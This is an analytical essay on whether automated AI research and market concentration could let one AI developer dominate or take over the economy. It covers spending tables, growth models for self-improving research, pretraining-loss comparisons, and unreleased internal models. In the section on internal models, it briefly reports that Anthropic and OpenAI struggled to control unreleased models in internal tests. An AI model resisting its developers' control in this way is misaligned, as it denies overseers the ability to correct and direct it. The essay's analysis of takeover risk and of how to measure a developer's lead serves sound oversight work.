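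They then computed an HHI from each company's share of the relationships, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.054 for computing power and hardware (540 on the usual scale) and 0.036 for models (360), which would normally indicate very little concentration. But the calculation gives a small licensing deal the same weight as an investment of billions of dollars, and the network includes customers as well as sellers. Nvidia could supply nearly every chip in the industry and still account for a small share of all documented relationships. Cen and colleagues say that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

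The data from Cen and colleagues are more useful for showing which companies others depend on. Google had the most relationships, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The most connected tenth of companies held 80% of all relationships. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration has risen since 2022, but their measures give conflicting results. The top tenth's share has risen since late 2023, but so has the number of equal-sized companies implied by the HHI, which indicates less concentration.

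### Who pays for the computing power

A few companies buy most of the computing power for AI, and the two best-known independent developers are not among them. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles capital spending figures for five American companies from their accounts and forecasts.

| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 (forecast) | Share of 2026 total |
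|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 billion | $83 billion | $200 billion | 26% |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $53 billion | $180 billion | 24% |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $44 billion | $175 billion | 23% |
| Meta | $31 billion | $39 billion | $135 billion | 18% |
| Oracle | $5 billion | $7 billion | $65 billion | 9% |
| Total | $155 billion | $226 billion | $755 billion | 100% |

The figures include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the increase is still very large. The five companies' spending was equivalent to 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 and should reach 2.4% in 2026. By comparison, investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s.

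OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies in this table. The Wachters' estimate of $285 billion for Amazon's spending in 2027 rests partly on contracts to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of computing capacity and Anthropic with five. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) In Davidson's scenario, one developer buys most of the world's AI computing power. No company is close to doing that, since the largest spender accounts for only about a quarter of the five companies' total. Alphabet may be the best placed of the five, because it designs its own AI chips, owns data centres and develops leading models.

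Ownership of AI computing power is much more concentrated by country than by company. Epoch AI found that 72% of new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, which makes an American monopoly easier to imagine than a Chinese one. We can't tell from this figure which American company would have the monopoly, or whether any would.

### How much growth the spending implies

The Wachters use this spending to infer how much more productive the companies expect AI to become. In their model, a firm's ideal amount of equipment is proportional to its productivity. If AI becomes twice as productive, companies want twice as many chips and data centres. The required rise in productivity is then

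new productivity / old productivity = (total spending / initial capital + 1 − d) / (1 + 3d)

where d is the share of equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The Wachters set d at 25%. They estimate initial capital at $620 billion, the amount that spending of $155 billion a year would just maintain. Total spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to about $2.45 trillion, including an estimated $1.09 trillion in 2027. The answer is about 2.7, so the companies are investing as if AI had become nearly three times as productive.

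They then consider what would happen if more jumps of the same size followed. To reflect great uncertainty, they assume a 50% chance of another jump in 2029 and the same chance in 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of US output | Extra GDP growth by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

Even the most extreme of these outcomes falls well short of an economic takeover. The whole AI sector would produce about $14.8 trillion a year, or 12% of today's gross world product, and several companies would share it. In Wachter and Wachter's slides on the paper, the sector's owners receive $4.9 trillion a year in that case and spend $3.2 trillion of it replacing old equipment. One company would pass the windfall threshold only if it received at least three-quarters of the remaining $1.7 trillion. With no further jumps, the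 owners of the entire sector would keep about $240 billion. A monopolist could earn more than this, because the model assumes that investments only break even.

The estimate depends on managers being right. The Wachters acknowledge that the spending might reflect a bubble, and their slides say that without a productivity boom the spending would be "the largest capital misallocation in history". Companies may also overspend because each hopes to win most of the market. If five companies each build enough data centres to serve half of all customers, together they will have two and a half times the capacity they need. The Wachters therefore repeated the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The required rise in productivity still ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so the spending implies high expectations even if the companies are racing to win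 the market.

Five companies are making this bet at once. This matters for the takeover argument because, if investors were confident that one developer would win, its rivals would struggle to raise such sums.

### Furman, Smith and the case for lasting profits

Economists disagree sharply about how to interpret this market. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, has written that "the leading edge of A.I. has become fiercely competitive" while many other industries have consolidated. The changes of leader, falling prices and rapid switching all support his claim. On this view, AI could be enormously useful without making any developer very profitable, and customers would get most of the gains.

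The economics writer Noah Smith once thought AI would be like airlines and solar power, which are important industries with low profits. By spring 2026, he had become less sure. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* argues that coding agents have given AI a hugely valuable use, and that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the business of renting out models. Smith says Meta and xAI seem unable to keep up.

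Smith's most interesting argument is about cybersecurity. If criminals attack a bank with the best available AI, the bank needs AI at least as good to defend itself, so neither side can rely on last year's model. He expects the same in other contests, such as lawsuits, financial trading and fraud prevention. Many customers would then pay a great deal for a small lead in capability, and cheap open-weight models a few months behind would not satisfy them.

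This explains why the best model can be very valuable, but its developer keeps that value only if nobody else has an equally good one. Suppose a bank would pay up to $100 million a year for the best defence, and running the model for the bank costs $5 million. A single developer could charge almost $100 million. If two developers had equally good models and competed on price, the bank might pay little more than $5 million. Smith's argument is therefore a reason to expect high profits for a company with a frontier monopoly or a small group whose members avoid price wars, but it doesn't explain how one company would get rid of the others.

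Smith also seems to have counted too few competitors. He treated Google as a follower, but in May 2026 Epoch AI put Google's best model only about two months behind OpenAI's and level with Anthropic's. Smith accepts that followers could catch up and drive down profits if progress slowed.

Sernau's forecast that customers would refuse to pay for restricted models was wrong. Anthropic has built a business with tens of billions of dollars in revenue by selling access to models that nobody can download, even though free alternatives were only months behind. LoRA made it cheap to adjust a model, but someone still had to pay for the powerful base model. Sernau was closer to the truth in doubting that secrecy could protect a lead, since rivals have repeatedly caught up.

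### A small group without a settled leader

A small group of companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supplies the most capable models, with Meta and a few others not far behind. None of them has held a large lead since OpenAI lost its lead in 2024. Many other developers compete to sell or give away slightly older models. Korinek and Vipra were therefore right that very high costs would keep most companies away from the frontier, but the number of suppliers there has risen since their first draft instead of falling to one or two.

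Whether the number of frontier developers shrinks depends on how fast the market grows compared with the cost of staying at the frontier. Suppose staying there costs each developer $30 billion a year, and customers together pay $100 billion a year more than the models cost to run. That is enough to cover the costs of three developers, but not four. If the cost of staying at the frontier doubles and the market doesn't grow, there is room for only one developer, but if both double, there is still room for three.

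Since 2023, fast market growth and patient investors have allowed several developers to keep up with rising costs. Anthropic and OpenAI were still losing money in 2026, so this competition depends partly on investors' willingness to fund losses. If investors stopped funding them, Google's advertising profits would give it a great advantage.

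## Whether automated AI research is widening the leaders' advantage

Rivals have repeatedly caught up with the leader in AI, but people were doing most of the research then, as they did at earlier superstar firms. AI developers are now handing more of their research to AI. If the company with the best AI can also improve its AI fastest, rivals may stop catching up, and the history of other firms would be a poor guide to how dominant that company could become.

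### What decides whether the feedback loop speeds up

Better AI can do more AI research, which leads to better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic has not reached that point and does not consider it inevitable.

The loop could also fade, because each discovery may be harder to make than the last. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) study the condition under which automated research makes growth accelerate. A simple version with one technology shows what the outcome depends on:

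growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^β

Here A is the amount of research that AI can do on a fixed number of chips, R is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to extra effort, and it is below 1 if doubling effort less than doubles the pace of progress. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does all of it, R rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. The table shows three cases in which λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

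| β | Months for each of the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Speeds up |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady |
| 1.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Fades |

AI researchers also need chips to run experiments, so extra research labour helps less if the supply of experiments stays fixed. Suppose research effort is labour raised to the power a, times experiments raised to the power 1 − a. Growth then accelerates only if a × λ is greater than β.

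Estimates of *a* differ widely. Anthropic observed that its Mythos model made employees about four times as productive, but estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of staff would be enough. It calculates that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies a figure of about eightfold. Each of these views can be converted into a value of *a*.

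| Staff speed-up needed to double the pace | Implied a | Pace after a fourfold staff speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 0.43 | 1.8 times |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 0.33 | 1.6 times |
| 40 times (Anthropic) | 0.19 | 1.3 times |

With λ at 1 and a fixed supply of experiments, the loop speeds up only if β is below a. On Anthropic's estimate, this would require ideas to become harder to find only very slowly. But better AI might also make experiments cheaper or choose more useful ones, which would loosen the limit.

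### A faster field or a longer lead

Even a feedback loop that speeds up does not necessarily lengthen the leader's lead in months. If a follower is three months behind when the leader builds an AI researcher that doubles its pace of progress, the follower may still be three months behind afterward.

If the follower builds an equally good AI researcher three months later, it is still three months behind. If it takes six months, the lag rises to four and a half months and stays there. If the follower never builds one, the lag reaches seven and a half months after a year and keeps growing.

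Automated research could produce a lasting monopoly if it stayed inside one company, but not if a second developer soon had it too. Most measurements that developers published in 2026 show how fast research is moving at one company. To judge whether that company's lead is widening, we also need to know how fast its rivals' research is moving.

### How much research AI does

The most widely reported figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which used ratings from the company's own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work.

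That is a very fast rise, but it measures Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if the work it leads is less important. Anthropic's models may also be poor judges of who led a project.

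OpenAI is automating research too. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company reported that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than its measures of coding and experiments suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks.

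Its agents are also much better at some tasks than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. A company that automated the checks could still have to wait for engineers to write that software.

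METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how much automated research speeds up AI progress. It studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

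Taken literally, that means progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, so AI multiplied that speed by about 1.7. This fits Anthropic's view in its August Risk Report, as summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR found that AI mainly helped human researchers and could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

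This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research at a leading developer. It is weaker evidence that the lead is widening, because METR did not run a matching study inside OpenAI or Google.

Public test scores suggest that speed-ups spread between companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index, regardless of which company held it, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch links the change to reasoning models and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the faster growth.

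The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, breaks this trend down by company. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, which put it ahead of its rivals. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, which let it catch up. On this account, each company sped up once, and Anthropic's speed-up might simply have come from the same change in training methods, made later.

That explanation partly conflicts with METR's view that AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's recent gain, though METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Nostalgebraist's comparison matters to the takeover argument even if METR is right, because OpenAI's earlier burst of progress did not give it a lasting lead.

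### Why OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 40%, its loss is about 0.92; at 50%, it is about 0.69. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

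In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

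The steeper line might mean AI had begun to improve OpenAI's research, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problem and used the research and computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, close to the break in the data, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

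The earlier data fit this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. After that pause, catching up would make the next stretch of the curve look very steep. The sample of held-out code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured loss.

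Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI by publishing his company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to a Chinese report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, then to 0.237 for the best released model in November 2026 and 0.225 for the best unreleased one.

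Anthropic's loss therefore fell about 1.4 times as fast after February 2025 as before if we count only released models, and 1.7 times as fast if we end with the unreleased model. The loss of its unreleased models fell by 0.013 between August and November, about three times the early pace, but three months is a short period. The companies used different test data, so we can't compare their levels of loss. Still, the decline sped up sevenfold at OpenAI and only moderately at Anthropic, which suggests that much of OpenAI's change was specific to OpenAI.

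A sevenfold change in loss also does not mean a sevenfold change in ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index and GPT-4o scored 127. The difference came from later training, which pretraining loss does not measure. Other indices of ability have not sped up the way OpenAI's loss did. In December, METR researchers suggested that models may differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

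Taken together, the loss data show that pretraining is improving faster at both companies. They don't show either company pulling away from the other.

### Better methods and more chips

Kaplan also reported that better algorithms, more than larger training runs, have driven recent gains in ability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, though outsiders had usually guessed higher.

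Automated AI research could strengthen or weaken a leader. Rivals with enough money can buy chips, but not methods they don't know about. If automated research gave a leader a stream of secret improvements, that leader could become hard to catch even if it didn't spend much more than its rivals.

But a small company can find better methods too. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro on tests of text prediction, with a training run that used about a fiftieth of the computing power and cost about $0.5 million. Magic could not make the same comparison with Claude or GPT models, because their developers do not release the pretrained versions, so it may still be far behind the leaders. But its result shows that large savings are available to a developer without 100,000 chips.

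Computing power might matter more once AI does most of the research. A company cannot turn ten times as many chips into ten times as many good human researchers, but it could use the chips to run ten times as many AI researchers, or to give each one more experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though individual training runs have been smaller than people thought. Rivals' past success at keeping up with much less computing power may therefore become less relevant.

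Automating AI research would favour a few well-funded companies over everyone else. One developer would benefit alone only if it had far more chips than the second-largest developer, or a much better AI system to do the research.

### The models that developers keep inside

Tests of public models don't cover some of the best AI. In the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control the unreleased models in internal tests.

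Some of these models' work is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems.

The figures 机器之心 took from Anthropic's charts show how far Anthropic's internal models had moved ahead. The scores again use Anthropic's version of Epoch's index.

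| Model | Released? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | No | 175.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, September 2026 | No | 181.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | No | 186.3 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | 176.4 |

Anthropic's internal model from September already scored higher than Fable 5.2, its best released model. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) applies a trend of 29 points a year to Anthropic's models. At that rate, the best internal model was almost three months ahead of Fable 5.2.

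Anthropic's best internal model was also about four months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. That comparison is between a private model and a public one, and Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's model only in its public one. OpenAI had a better internal model, with a loss of 0.732 on the company's code compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but its score on the index is not public. If that model were no more capable than GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic would lead OpenAI by about four months. The actual lead is probably shorter, and OpenAI might even be ahead.

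If a second company also has a model that can automate AI research, that weakens the case that one developer will become a monopolist. The second company doesn't have to copy each of the leader's discoveries, and it gives customers and suppliers an alternative. In Davidson's scenario, the leader needs a period without such a rival.

Two companies could still share enormous power. If both stopped releasing their best models, customers could not use those models and other developers could not train on their answers. Mills describes a debate in which some people favour keeping frontier models inside the top companies and selling access only through products for particular fields, such as science or enterprise work. The two companies might then compete with their own customers in many industries. This would make a takeover by a small group easier to imagine, but each company would remain the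 other's strongest competitor.

Safety concerns could also narrow a lead. Anthropic told Mills that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and OpenAI has adopted requirements that could slow its releases. If the leader paused to make a model safe, the second company would have time to catch up unless it paused too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers adopt common limits on capability and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If the leaders waited at those limits, other developers would have time to catch up.

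### How fast research gains reach the economy

A developer with a growing research lead would still have to turn that lead into output. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capability. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence.

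They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A computer can check whether a new training method lowers a model's loss. It is much harder to check whether a hospital has reorganised its wards well, and trying out the new arrangement may take years. AI research could therefore speed up long before the rest of the economy does.

If organisations are slow to adopt new AI, a short research lead would be worth much less. Suppose a new model would let hospitals halve their costs, but they need five years to reorganise around it. A developer four months ahead would have competitors for most of those five years. Slow adoption would also give governments longer to notice that one company was becoming too powerful.

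Their argument applies less well to a developer that uses AI inside its own business. The share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from almost zero to about a quarter in six months, far faster than most companies make important changes. A developer might also build new factories around AI instead of waiting for old ones to adapt, and so avoid some of the habits and internal conflicts that slow established firms.

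The disagreement is therefore partly about whether existing organisations or an AI developer would do the work. If AI spreads mainly through existing organisations, Kapoor and colleagues have the stronger case. A takeover would require a developer that can bypass those organisations. So far, AI developers have changed their own research much more than they have replaced other industries.

### How to tell whether the lead is growing

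The most useful measurement would be the gap in months between the first and second developers, based on their best internal models:

lead = date the second developer reaches a score − date the first developer reached it

An evaluator would have to repeat this as scores rose. Suppose the leader's internal model reaches 190 in January and the second developer's reaches it in March. If the leader then reaches 200 in April and the second developer does in June, the whole field is moving quickly but the lead is still two months. If the second developer doesn't reach 200 until December, the lead has grown to eight months. Automated research would be a likely cause if the leader had also started using much better automated researchers than the second developer.

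The models would have to take the same tests with similar amounts of computing power per answer. Pretraining loss would not be enough, because it doesn't reflect later training and each developer measures it on different text. The evaluator would also need to include Google, whose best internal model might be in first or second place. The results would be harder to interpret because Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, which could shrink its lead even if its automated researchers were improving.

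No one has published such a series. Anthropic's scores for its own models come close, but there are no comparable scores from inside OpenAI. According to 机器之心, the two companies have agreed to give independent evaluators access similar to that of their own staff. If those evaluators tested both companies' internal models every month, they could detect a growing lead before customers saw the models.
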